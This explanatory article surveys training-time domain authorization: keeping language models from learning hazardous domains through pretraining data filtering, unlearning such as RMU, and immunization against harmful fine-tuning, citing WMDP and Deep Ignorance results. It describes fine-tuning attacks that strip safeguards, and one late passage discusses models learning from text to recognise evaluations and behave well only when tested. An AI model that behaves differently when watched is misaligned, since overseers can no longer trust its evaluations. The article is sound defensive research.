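# Training-time domain authorization: restricting what an AI model can learn

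## What training-time domain authorization is

Training-time domain authorization is an approach to AI safety that tries to control what a model can learn, whereas most safety work tries to control what a finished model does. A developer picks a domain, such as the laboratory knowledge used to make biological weapons, and tries to make it impossible, hard or expensive to train a model in that domain. Domenic Rosati, of Dalhousie University in Canada, and his colleagues set out the programme under this name in 2024. Parts of the idea are older, and much other work fits the description without using the name.

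The approach addresses a weakness in ordinary safeguards. A chatbot that declines dangerous requests at release can stop declining them after a little more training, even if someone other than its developer does the training. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of GPT-J, a freely available model that someone trained further on posts from the forum 4chan, mostly toxic content and hate speech, and then used to post there. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) still opens with this problem, noting that a small amount of harmful data can rapidly shift a model that was safe at release. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), from Rosati's group, makes what it calls the Vulnerability Argument, which holds that if people can easily remove a model's safeguards, the model is unsafe, however well it behaves in use.

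The word "easily" is important because any safeguard can probably be removed with enough effort. The practical question is how difficult a defender can make removal, and for whom.

### Training, fine-tuning and unlearning

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage, in which the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous corpus from the tokens before it. A formula called the loss scores the predictions. The loss is lower when the model gave more probability to the token that actually followed. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and each such adjustment is called a step.

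Fine-tuning continues an existing model's training on a smaller dataset to teach it a new subject or manner. This is worrying because someone who fine-tunes a finished model doesn't have to repeat the pretraining, which takes far more data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their largest fine-tuning attack on those models used 300 million tokens, roughly 1/1,800 of that amount.

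Who can do this depends on how the model is released. Anyone can download and change the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. With a closed model, the parameters stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests through an interface (an API) that the provider can monitor and filter. Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies the data and the provider runs the training. A thief who copies a closed model's parameters can, in practice, change them as freely as those of an open-weight model.

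Before release, developers commonly train a model to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, call this the primary safeguard against malicious use. It targets the model's answers and may leave its knowledge intact. Unlearning is extra training, done after pretraining, that is meant to suppress what the model has learned about a subject.

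The usual example is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which comes from the same paper by Li and colleagues (one version of the paper calls it Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). RMU needs two datasets, a "forget set" of text from the unwanted domain and a "retain set" of harmless text. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the later layers work from. On the forget set, RMU trains the model to shift its activations in a chosen direction, which leaves the later layers with little they can use. On the retain set, it penalises any drift from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls the method efficient because it disturbs only a short window of layers and updates the parameters of just one. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder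 Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) says it requires a lot of computation, since it has to run through both datasets and compute gradients (the direction and size of each parameter update).

Li and colleagues found that the method cut their models' scores on a test of hazardous knowledge while mostly preserving general ability, and researchers still compare new methods against it, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). But they designed it for closed models, where the provider can apply unlearning before serving the model, or again after a customer has fine-tuned it. Developers who release a model's weights can't reapply unlearning to the copies other people fine-tune. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed safeguards added after pretraining and report that attackers can consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer. An unlearned model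 therefore counts as a success for training-time domain authorization only if the knowledge is also hard to restore.

### The 2024 proposal

In *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, a short post that grew out of an AI Safety Camp project, Rosati and colleagues (2024) ask how to stop systems from learning a specified behaviour. They contrast this with inference-time domain authorization, which keeps a finished model from behaving in certain ways when someone runs it (inference). They include conventional safety guards in this second category, along with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training.

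That last item can confuse a newcomer, because the developer applies it during training. The classification depends on what a method guards against. Human feedback shapes how the model answers users but does nothing in particular to hinder the next person who trains it. The post concedes that the distinction may seem artificial, but defends it as practical because it lets researchers assume good behaviour at release and work on what happens afterwards. The post also acknowledges that a model that resists retraining but misbehaves at release is still unsafe, so neither line of work replaces the other.

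Rosati and colleagues say that training-time domain authorization is "not a general solution to safety or alignment", alignment being the problem of getting AI systems to act on people's values and intentions. Somebody still has to decide which domains to authorize, which they consider a fundamental alignment problem itself. They expect the method to be useful mostly against nearer-term risks, such as help with weapons development, illegal content on a massive scale, and fraud campaigns, where people may agree more easily on what to forbid. They also suggest that a system unable to learn certain goals or strategies might be less prone to deception or power-seeking, but they leave that connection for later work.

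### The formal statement

The proposal writes θ (theta) for the parameters of the network, all of them together. D is the domain, and a dataset of examples stands in for it. L_D is a loss that measures how well a network with parameters θ imitates those examples, with lower values meaning closer imitation. Learning the domain then becomes a search for the parameters that make this loss as small as possible:

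θ_D = argmin L_D(θ)

"Argmin" means the value of θ at which L_D is lowest, so θ_D is a model that has learned the domain as well as it can. Fine-tuning never reaches that exact point, but it lowers the loss step by step from the model's starting parameters, and an attacker can stop once the model is good enough. The defender, the person or organisation that wants to protect the model, therefore sets a threshold in advance, a loss below which the model would imitate the domain too well. The goal is to find starting parameters, θ*, that make it as hard as possible for an attacker to train the model below the threshold.

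Training-time domain authorization makes a demanding assumption, which is that defenders lose all control of a model once they release it or someone steals it. From then on they cannot monitor it, patch it or switch it off. The attacker chooses the data, the training algorithm and the number of steps, while the defender chooses only the weights the attacker starts from. A provider of a fine-tuning service has an easier task because it handles every training run. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* covers both situations and in both excludes attackers with the budget to train a model from scratch.

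The same paper makes "as much difficulty as possible" more precise by counting training steps. It replaces the loss with a score f for how harmful the model's output is, for instance from a toxicity classifier, and the defender sets a ceiling φ on that score. Under strong resistance, f never exceeds φ, however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance, f eventually exceeds φ, and the defender tries to delay this until the attacker's budget has run out.

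No one has yet achieved strong resistance. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, write that no known method definitively prevents people from training open weights for harmful ends. They also prove that when a defence works by slowing training down, as a broad class of them do, an attacker who knows enough can restore the original speed, although the model grows in proportion to the effort. They still consider such defences useful where nobody is trying to defeat them, for example to prevent accidental misuse.

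Taken literally, the formal goal also has a useless solution: a developer could release random weights, and the attacker would have to do all of the pretraining. *Immunization* rules this out with a condition it calls stability, which requires the protected model to perform about as well as the unprotected one on a reference dataset of harmless tasks. It adds an optional condition, trainability, which requires that the protected model can still learn harmless new tasks at about the usual speed. Trainability is desirable for social as much as technical reasons. If a defence blocks all fine-tuning, many people with innocent purposes will want to remove it, and some of them will work out how.

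The 2024 post leaves most of the hard work as open questions. These include how a defender can reliably specify a domain and its threshold, how to find θ*, and how an outside body could certify that a given θ* works. It is also unclear whether any method can prevent training in principle or whether all of them only increase the resources it requires, and how to guarantee the size of that increase. Another open question is whether a defence built on an approximation of the domain works on the actual domain. Defenders will usually have only an approximation, since they cannot count on seeing the attacker's dataset.

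### Authorized domains before 2024

Rosati and colleagues say they first met the question in Henderson and colleagues' work on self-destructing models, which aims to make a released model harder to adapt to a harmful task. They also point to non-transferable learning. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) aimed to protect commercial image classifiers as intellectual property. Existing protections could show who owned a model, or lock it with a secret key so that only paying customers could run it, but a customer with the key could still apply the model to any data. Wang and colleagues proposed to also restrict which data a model would work on, and called this applicability authorization. They also give the example of a company that trains a recommendation system on adults and wants it to fail for teenagers.

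The method takes a source domain, where the model should work, and an auxiliary domain, where it should not. In simplified form, training minimises

L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis)

L_S is the loss on the source domain, and L_A is the loss on the auxiliary domain. L_dis measures the distance between the model's internal representations of the two domains, α is a scaling factor, and β is a cap. Because of the minus sign, minimizing the total trains the model to do well on the source domain, do badly on the auxiliary domain, and separate its representations of the two. The cap keeps training from ruining the model's other abilities in order to worsen its performance on the auxiliary domain further.

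One experiment used images of handwritten and printed digits, where random guessing gives about 10% accuracy. It trained a classifier on digits with varied backgrounds and treated MNIST, a standard set of plain handwritten digits, as unauthorized. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.0% to 11.7%, while accuracy on the authorized set fell from 91.3% to 89.2%. A second version of the method needs no sample of the unauthorized domain. It generates artificial data similar to the source data and trains the model to fail on it. *Model Barrier* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later tried to draw a tighter boundary around the authorized domain. It addressed the same commercial concern, that a user with a valid licence might quietly move a good model to a similar task to save money.

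Non-transferable learning mostly restricts where a finished classifier works, which is an inference-time result under the 2024 distinction. Its connection to the training-time problem is the term L_dis. Wang and colleagues reasoned that without this term, the model might tell the domains apart only in its final classifying part, which an attacker could retrain with a handful of labelled images. The later programme keeps the idea of authorising domains and makes resistance to retraining the main goal. It also moves to language models, where domains have much less clear boundaries than sets of digits do.

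### Where a restriction can act

Developers can intervene earliest by filtering their own training data. Before pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, whereas safeguards added after pretraining have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen. The formal statement allows any method of obtaining θ*, so a model that was never trained on the domain is a valid candidate. However, only someone who pretrains a model can use this method, and the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the prompt.

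Other methods start with a model that has already learned too much and change its weights before release so that later training works poorly. These methods include self-destructing models and representation noising, which comes from Rosati's group and tries to turn the model's internal representations of harmful text into noise. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes representation noising as a shift from keeping outputs safe on the surface to eliminating the information that an attacker could recover.

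A restriction can also limit people's access to data or training services, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. The would-be trainer then lacks either the dataset D or a place to run the search. Li and colleagues share their corpus of biology papers for unlearning research only with users who register for it, and a company that sells fine-tuning can refuse a customer or a dataset. Henderson and colleagues class licences, access agreements and export controls on chips as structural mechanisms, as opposed to technical ones that alter the model, and doubt that structural mechanisms are enough on their own. Meta released its Llama model only to vetted applicants, but the weights were soon circulating on BitTorrent. Export controls on chips can hamper pretraining, but an adversary who already has the weights can adapt them on ordinary hardware.

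## Choosing the domain to withhold and setting its boundary

Whichever of these methods a developer uses, they first have to decide which text belongs to the withheld domain (the knowledge the model is not meant to learn) and which belongs to the retained domain (everything else). A phrase like "dangerous biology" is too vague for this, because a filter has to classify every document. The main corpus that O'Brien and colleagues worked with had about 410 million documents, far more than people could read. In practice, developers make the boundary precise with a written definition, examples that experts have already sorted, and a benchmark (a standard test) of what the finished model should not know.

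### Turning a phrase into a rule

Li and colleagues wrote a fairly explicit definition for computer attacks. They collected passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had a language model score each one from 0 to 10 for offensive content. Only passages that scored 9 or more went into the withheld set. They instructed the model to look for enough procedural detail for a reader to carry out an attack, and a textbook or piece of code about hacking did not qualify without it. Because the rule depends on how usable a text is, a news story about ransomware would normally fall outside it.

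For biology, the definition consists mostly of examples. Li and colleagues withheld the papers used to write their benchmark questions. For the retained set, they sampled general biology papers and used keywords to screen out the withheld topics. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from both sets, which contain 24,453 withheld papers and 66,360 retained ones. A filter trained on these examples learns to recognize worrying scientific papers, but the same facts can appear in lecture transcripts, news articles and exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those forms as extra examples.

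The benchmark, WMDP-Bio, is a set of multiple-choice questions in six categories. Li and colleagues based it on an account of how someone might make a biological weapon, from the idea through designing, building and testing an agent to releasing it. The counts below come from a version with 1,520 questions, but O'Brien and colleagues used one with 1,273.

- *Bioweapons and bioterrorism* covers past weapons programmes and attacks.
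- *Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (281 questions) covers published research on making existing pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease.
- *Viral vector research* (345) covers viruses that scientists have altered to carry genes into cells.
- *Reverse genetics and easy editing* covers ways of reconstructing and altering viruses.
- *Expanding access* (152) covers knowledge that would make pathogens easier to obtain, such as weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders.
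- *Dual-use virology* (240) covers research on viruses that has both medical and hostile uses.

None of the benchmark's questions is supposed to be dangerous in itself, since a public list of dangerous questions would help attackers. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into green, yellow and red levels. Green is ordinary biology, such as what mitochondria do, yellow includes expert virology and reverse genetics, and red is something like a recipe for smallpox. The benchmark tests only yellow knowledge, which comes before red knowledge, is close to it or forms part of it. They hope that a model without yellow knowledge will also lack red knowledge.

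They checked this with 122 biology questions that they had written for the benchmark but withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is useful evidence, but the private questions were written through the same process and also test the recall of facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images or using tools. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails probably can't help much with a weapon, while a model that passes may still be unable to put the facts together.

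### Virology on both sides of the line

The viral vector category, more than a fifth of the questions, shows how hard the boundary is to draw. One public question asks which vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist might well look up. Some vaccines also use viral vectors. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits but include the topic because they believe wide public access to this information would bring little value and could do harm. They may be right, but this is a judgement about who needs the information, and other experts could reasonably have decided differently.

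Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that restrictions on a model's capabilities should be hard limits that hold in every context. But they see the same difficulty with rules about whole subjects, which can't separate helpful uses of knowledge from harmful ones. Vaccine developers need virology, for example, but the same knowledge can help someone synthesise a pathogen.

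Researchers disagree about whether to withhold introductory virology. MMLU, a standard 57-subject exam for language models, has a virology section. Li and colleagues wanted their models to keep the knowledge it tests and counted its loss as a fault in their method. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, treat virology as part of medicine, the domain they withheld. O'Brien and colleagues left the section out of the tests they used to check what their models had kept, because it overlaps too much with WMDP-Bio. Their finding that filtering did little harm to general biology therefore covers only high-school and college biology, and doesn't show how much virology the models lost.

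The filter probably removed some general biology documents too. It starts from a list of 6,178 terms, and a published sample of 100 includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" (part of how the body remembers an infection) and "virological surveillance". A term could stay on the list if 40% of its appearances in the labelled papers were in withheld ones, so more than half might be in papers that experts had classed as general biology. The strictest version of the filter removed any document with at least two listed terms, and a plain account of how flu vaccines work could easily contain that many.

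O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. They take performance on WMDP-Bio as their target and acknowledge that they do not tackle the specification problem of stating exactly what is acceptable and what isn't. They add that in real use, attempts to draw precise boundaries usually leave grey areas that people can exploit.

### Why researchers practise on medicine

Much of the evidence comes from a proxy domain, a harmless subject that researchers withhold in place of a dangerous one. Rathi and Radford withheld medicine and tried to keep biology. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to show any dangerous ability, so there would have been nothing to remove. Their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters, and even these did poorly on the relevant tests when trained on general web text, so the researchers switched to educational web pages to get a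 reasonable starting point.

Medicine suits this purpose because it has plenty of text, established exams, and a closely related field, biology, whose knowledge the model should keep. Rathi and Radford measured how well their models predicted medical papers, biology preprints, and papers from unrelated fields. They also gave the largest models multiple-choice exams. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical questions and showed no noticeable loss in the retained subjects.

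This shows that a developer can separate two closely related bodies of knowledge at that scale, given good enough labels. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because medicine is such a broad and common subject that a filter that misses a few articles leaves the model with only a small part of it. In a narrow domain, the few documents a filter misses might be the important ones. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that filtering requires finding almost all the data behind a capability, and that tracing capabilities to particular data is still an open research problem.

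A proxy can also make a defence look weaker than it would be in the real domain. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models with a ready-made collection of papers, but the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. An attacker who wanted hazardous material might find it much harder to assemble a good training set. Nobody knows how much this would help the defence, because the relationship between the effort spent on such a dataset and its effect on a model is poorly understood.

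### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering has worked well for biology and medicine, but the results for toxic text, such as abuse and hate speech, are much less encouraging. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained a series of models on corpora with increasing amounts of toxic text, then applied several detoxification techniques to each. The models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they were also easier to detoxify.

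The likely reason is that, in the experiments, models trained on more toxic data became better at recognising toxic content, and their internal representation of toxicity was less entangled with other features. A correction could then presumably reduce toxicity without disturbing much else. But too much toxic data can again make toxicity harder to steer.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) includes a method that keeps difficult subjects in the corpus but changes how the text presents them. One prompt has a language model rewrite a harmful text as a conversation between a parent and a middle-school-age child. The parent must discuss all the original ideas and explain why they are sensitive, and every statement must be safe out of context. The rationale, according to O'Brien and colleagues, is that a model sometimes needs to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. They report that in two toxicity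 studies, safety-trained models that had been filtered were sometimes less robust to certain prompt-based attacks than safety-trained models that had not.

O'Brien and colleagues then ran their own tests on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one ordinary and one trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers for 1,218 steps, then measured how often the models complied on 250 further examples. The filtered model was at best slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning. It was substantially more vulnerable, on average, to attacks that put examples in the prompt without changing the weights. Their biology filter had held up far better, though on larger models and a different kind of test. They warn against assuming that results from such small models extend to state-of-the-art ones.

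To reconcile these findings, O'Brien and colleagues propose a distinction between knowledge and propensities. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as writing abusively or trying to comply with a harmful request. It doesn't require precise facts, so removing documents may do little to prevent it. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model that never sees those documents has little information to learn it from.

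The hypothesis seems plausible, and the experiments may appear to conflict partly because they define failure differently. The jailbreaking tests count any attempt to comply as a failure, while the biology tests count only correct answers. A model that knows no virology could try to help with a weapon and still be useless, whereas any attempt to write abuse is itself abusive. Rathi and Radford add some support, finding that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, the opposite of what the toxicity results would suggest.

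The existing studies differ in model size, training data and attacks as well as in what they filtered, so a proper test would hold more of these factors constant. Researchers could pretrain models of one size on one corpus, filtering out a body of knowledge for some and a propensity for others, with filters of similar accuracy. They could then attack all the models with the same budget and score each answer on whether the model tried to comply and whether the answer was correct. If the hypothesis holds, filtering knowledge should durably reduce correct answers even when it doesn't reduce attempts to comply, and filtering a propensity should produce no such durable change.

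It would also help to test precision and rarity separately, since the hypothesis combines them. Filtering worked for medicine, which is precise but not rare, so rarity may not be essential. A good test of whether precision matters would be to filter out a rare propensity, such as an unusual style of insult that appears in only a few documents. If filtering removed it permanently, precision would look less important too.

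### Which domains come apart most easily

A domain is a better candidate for withholding if a model can lose it without getting much worse at other things. Li and colleagues think biology is the most promising of the three fields they cover. They argue, for example, that a model could lose its knowledge of historical bioweapons programmes without getting much worse at general biology or at developing countermeasures.

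They wrote a chemistry benchmark but did not try to make a model unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability. Questions on a single topic, such as synthesis, can range from harmless to very hazardous. Computer security poses a different problem because defenders use most of the same knowledge as attackers. For example, one search term for the withheld set was "fuzzing", which means feeding a program unexpected inputs to find its faults, and ordinary software developers do this routinely.

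Their unlearning experiments give a rough measure of overlap. The table shows the percentage of questions that the model Zephyr-7B answered correctly before and after unlearning. Guessing would give 25%. The biology and computer-security rows come from a single model that unlearned both subjects.

| Subject removed | Before → after | Neighbour to keep | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.5 → 29.3 | Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 |
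| | | College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 |
| Computer attacks | 42.9 → 24.9 | Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 |
| | | College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 |

Unlearning physics leaves mathematics almost intact, while unlearning law also removes knowledge of jurisprudence. The figures for this model don't show that biology is easier to separate than computer security, since its virology score fell to chance level. Results for a larger model, Yi-34B, better support the researchers' view that biology is easier to separate. Its college biology score dropped from 88.2% to 81.9%, while its college computer science score dropped from 67% to 52%, which suggests that unlearning computer attacks also damaged ordinary computing knowledge.

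These results come from a 2024 method that protected only general Wikipedia text, so the training did nothing specific to preserve virology knowledge. The results reflect the method as much as the domain, and a developer who filters with well-labelled examples from both sides of the boundary might do better.

Text about AI systems is a more unusual candidate. It includes stories and discussions in which an AI deceives or overpowers people, as well as descriptions of how evaluators test models. The worry is that a model could learn from the stories to act like the AI in them, and from the test descriptions to recognise a test and behave well only during it. Acting like the AI in a story is a propensity rather than knowledge, and if toxicity is a fair guide, removing the stories might not prevent it and might make it harder to correct later. Filtering looks more promising for the details of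 particular tests, which are closer to precise knowledge and appear in fewer documents.

Even so, a capable model might work out that it is being tested without having read about the test. Siddiqui and colleagues raise the general problem that models may rebuild withheld knowledge from the harmless facts that remain. The knowledge is also dual-use, since a model that knows nothing about deceptive AI or evaluations would be a poor assistant to the people who study them.

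### Who loses the knowledge, and who decides

A badly placed boundary mostly harms people with ordinary reasons to ask. A vaccine researcher may get worse answers about viruses, and someone who defends a hospital's network may get worse answers about attacks. A virologist who already has the right paper can put it in the prompt to recover some of the lost help, but this is harder for a student who doesn't know which paper to look for. A company that runs a closed model can also offer approved users an unrestricted version, but nobody can make that exception for an open-weight model whose weights never contained the knowledge.

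A developer could instead list the abilities it wants and collect data only for those. Siddiqui and colleagues call this data curation and doubt that any such list could be complete. Curation would exclude any topic that nobody thought about, whereas filtering would leave it in, so the people who need that topic would have to notice that it is missing and ask for it.

So far, developers and the experts they consult have made most of these decisions. Li and colleagues drew on academics, technical consultants and outside biosecurity experts, and took legal advice on American export controls. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several commercial developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Without those details, a user who gets a poor answer about vaccines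 cannot tell whether the model is weak or the developer withheld the subject.

Biosecurity experts are well placed to judge how dangerous a piece of knowledge is, but they have less authority to decide how much gene-therapy knowledge everyone else should go without. Developers could at least publish their written definitions before pretraining and let people in the affected fields object, since changing the boundary afterwards can mean expensive retraining. They would have good reason not to publish everything, because a full list of what they consider most dangerous would show an attacker what to read. O'Brien and colleagues kept their collection of removed documents private as a precaution. An outside reviewer with access to both the definition and the removed documents could check the boundary without making the documents public.

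## Removing documents from the pretraining data

Once a developer has decided what to withhold, the simplest way to keep a model from learning it is to delete the relevant documents before pretraining. A large language model could sort the documents, but running one over hundreds of millions of them would take a great deal of compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used a two-stage filter instead. A keyword search, which takes little enough compute to run on every document, picks out suspicious ones, and a small trained classifier then examines those.

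### How the two-stage filter works

The keywords come from the biology papers that Li and colleagues had marked as withheld. O'Brien and colleagues put the number of source papers at 24,453, but report in their appendix that they used 15,231 of them to build the filter. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, went through the papers and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. In a second pass, it dropped terms with no clear link to biological risk on their own. After a further check on how often each term also appeared in general biology papers, 6,178 terms remained.

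Any document with at least two of these terms goes to the classifier. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents had fewer and went straight into the training data. The search only compares strings of characters, so it runs on ordinary processors instead of the expensive chips that train the model.

The researchers built the classifier by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them from the withheld domain. The classifier scores each chunk of a document from 0 to 1, and the filter rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. They set the threshold low, at 0.0105. In the last phase of pretraining, this removed about 5% of documents, compared with about 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

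The filter has two main versions. The "strong" filter doesn't use the classifier. It deletes every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. The "weak" filter does the same in the main phase but uses the classifier in the last phase, called annealing, in which developers train on a smaller amount of better and more specialised text. During annealing, the strong filter removed 9.36% of documents and the weak filter removed 4.96%.

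Deleting this much biology text could weaken a model's knowledge of science in general. For the weak filter, the researchers therefore replaced the deleted documents with ones that the keyword search had flagged but the classifier had cleared. They also repeated a small part of the filtered models' data so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

The filter costs little next to the training itself. O'Brien and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations in one training run as

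C = 8.32 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 8.32 is a factor they measured on their own system. With 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, C is about 3.14 × 10²² operations. The most expensive version of the filter, which used the classifier in both phases, took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% as much. About half of that went on generating extra examples to train the classifier. A larger model would probably make the share smaller still, since the cost of scanning a corpus doesn't depend on the size of the model that later trains on it.

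### How many documents the filter gets wrong

A filter's precision is the share of the documents it removes that belong to the withheld domain, and its recall is the share of that domain's documents that it removes. On a test set of papers and web pages, the keyword list had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%.

To see what this would mean in practice, take a corpus of one million documents, from which the strong filter removes 84,200:

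- Correct removals: 84,200 × 0.44 ≈ 37,000
- Mistaken removals: 84,200 − 37,000 ≈ 47,000
- Withheld-domain documents in the whole corpus: 37,000 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 37,750
- Withheld-domain documents still in the corpus: 37,750 − 37,000 ≈ 750

More than half of the deleted documents should have been kept, and about one target document in fifty is missed. At 750 missed per million documents, the real corpus of about 410 million would still contain roughly 300,000 target documents.

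These figures are only an illustration, because the filter's precision on the corpus almost certainly differs from its precision on the test set. The published numbers imply that the keyword list flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in the test set. It can't have flagged harmless documents at that rate in the corpus, where it flagged only 8.42% of all documents. The harmless test documents were unusually hard to classify, since many were general biology papers or web pages that the keyword list had already flagged. This makes the filter look less precise than it is. However, over a third of the test documents came from the withheld domain, surely a far larger share than on the web, which makes the filter look more precise.

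If only 1% of the million documents belonged to the withheld domain, the filter would catch 9,800 of those 10,000 and miss 200, but it would also remove 74,400 other documents by mistake, for a precision of about 12%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because O'Brien and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the actual corpus, which would have required labelling a great many documents. They say that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

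The published samples support this. The weak filter removed a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament that was cancelled because of COVID-19, and a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave. The keyword search flagged both, and the classifier then rejected them. This may be partly because some of the classifier's training labels came from a language model that was told to withhold borderline documents and to lean towards withholding technical text about COVID. Most of the documents the weak filter removed from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, also looked harmless.

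Language is another source of error. The main corpus and the classifier's training examples were in English, and the researchers suspect that translation exercises in the annealing data confused the classifier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes among the difficulties of filtering the many languages of internet text, cultural bias in moderation, and the dependence of harm on context in many cases. A company that trains on dozens of languages would probably need labelled examples in many of them, and experts who can check those examples.

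### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without the filters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of annealing data, half of it more web text and the rest mostly academic papers, Wikipedia articles and worked instructions. They included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP-Bio, the test of hazardous biology knowledge, since the filters would otherwise have had little to prevent.

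The table gives the results in per cent. The first column of scores leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model is given each option separately, and its answer is the one to which it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25% in both. The general average covers MMLU (a 57-subject exam) and three tests of common sense and reading.

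| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

When each answer option was scored separately, the filtered models did no better than guessing. When they saw all the options together, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, so either they had picked up some of the knowledge or they could work out some answers from the wording. Extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of the unfiltered model and a filtered one by about two points each and left the gap unchanged, so lack of practice with exams doesn't explain the drop.

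Filtering barely changed the general scores. The strong filter lowered the average by about half a point and MMLU by 1.7 points. The weak filter seems to have raised the average, but most of the gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores are easy to shift (they also rose by eight to ten points after the extra multiple-choice training), so the gain is poor evidence that filtering helps.

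The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the withheld papers for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. None of the ten earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues use for comparison had trained for more than 3,000 steps. The test was demanding because the withheld papers include some that Li and colleagues used to write the benchmark questions. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge, as the filtered models' biology scores were unchanged after the same amount of training on Wikipedia text.

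This is probably the best evidence so far that a restriction on training data can outlast an attempt to undo it. An attacker who fine-tunes a model with a safeguard added late may only have to uncover knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn most of it for the first time. But the result covers only the attacks the researchers tried, and they acknowledge that better ones might do more and that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms.

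The models were also weak by ordinary standards. The unfiltered one scored 52.8% on the full biology benchmark, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger, scored 72.4%. The researchers stopped training once their model passed 50%, to save money for more filtering experiments. None of their models had the instruction tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and the benchmark tests factual knowledge, so the results don't show whether a filtered model could help someone plan an experiment or fix one that had failed.

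A larger model might also learn more from the documents that a filter misses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines the effect of size in models trained on protein sequences, measuring how much computation it takes to teach a model what the filter kept it from learning.

### Adding false documents

Teaching a model false information might make it harder to retrain than withholding the information, since an attacker would presumably have to correct the errors as well as supply the facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the withheld papers with errors. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms in ways that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other replaced most of the content with scrambled school biology, in one case calling the anthrax bacterium "a nuclear, cellular,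 acidic, mitochondrial virus".

They mixed these documents into the annealing data of models whose pretraining data had already gone through the strong filter. On the multiple-choice test, fine-tuning seemed to restore the models' biology knowledge slightly more slowly than with filtering alone. On the other tests, the false documents did not help suppress that knowledge and often raised the models' scores. This surprised the researchers because Anthropic had earlier used synthetic documents to implant false beliefs in a model.

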